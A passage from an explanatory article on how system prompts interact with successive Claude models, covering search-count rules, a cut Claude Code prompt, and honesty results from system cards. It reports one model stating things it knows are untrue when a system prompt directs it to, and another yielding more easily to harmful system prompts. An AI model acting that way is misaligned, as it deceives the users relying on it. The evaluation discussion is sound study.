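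Outsiders could test this for Claude by using the API to compare its sycophancy with and without the published prompt at several conversation lengths. The result would be approximate because, as Willison found, Anthropic doesn't publish every part of the prompt that its apps use.

### Old prompts on new models

A prompted habit may also change when the model does, and a prompt written for one model can have too strong an effect on the next. The Fable 5 prompt specified how many searches Claude should make for easy and hard questions, up to ten for the hardest. The 5.1 prompt replaces these numbers with an instruction to search as many times as needed. Breunig suggests that the model may have followed the numbers too literally. He also partly blames an unexplained rule against bullet points for Fable 5's habit of packing curt, list-like points into dense paragraphs, which obeyed the rule without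 improving the prose.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic made this cut for its newer models. One reason, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, is that strong rules had been wrong for some requests, and the company now prefers to rely on the model's judgement. Some of the guidance that was in the prompt now has to come from training. This doesn't show that the newer models forget less. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that model retains instructions well over tasks lasting several days, but the reminder for long conversations was still in its chat prompt.

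The drug assistant's instruction about probabilities could have the same problem after an upgrade. A more literal model might attach "99%" to "You're welcome", or give a number where the old model would have asked for the patient's weight. Some companies avoid the problem by not upgrading. In March 2026, almost two years after its release, GPT-4o was still the most-used model in traffic observed by the monitoring company Datadog, and Breunig attributes such continued use to prompts tuned to one model. These companies' prompted habits may last, but only because the model's weights stay the same.

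### Honesty results in system cards

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. In some cases, it more often states things it knows are untrue because a system prompt told it to. Trained honesty can therefore weaken from one version to the next, even when the developer deliberately trains for it.

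In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less prone to hallucination (stating invented facts) and sycophancy than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more easily influenced by harmful system prompts. A model's resistance to users can evidently increase while its resistance to operators decreases. Instruction-hierarchy training could produce this pattern, but the cards can't establish the cause because so many things change between two models.

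Both comparisons are qualitative, so they show the direction of a change but not its size. They also don't distinguish the first turn of a conversation from the hundredth. A hospital choosing a model for long shifts would need to run the same honesty test at both points, once with its own system prompt and once with none.
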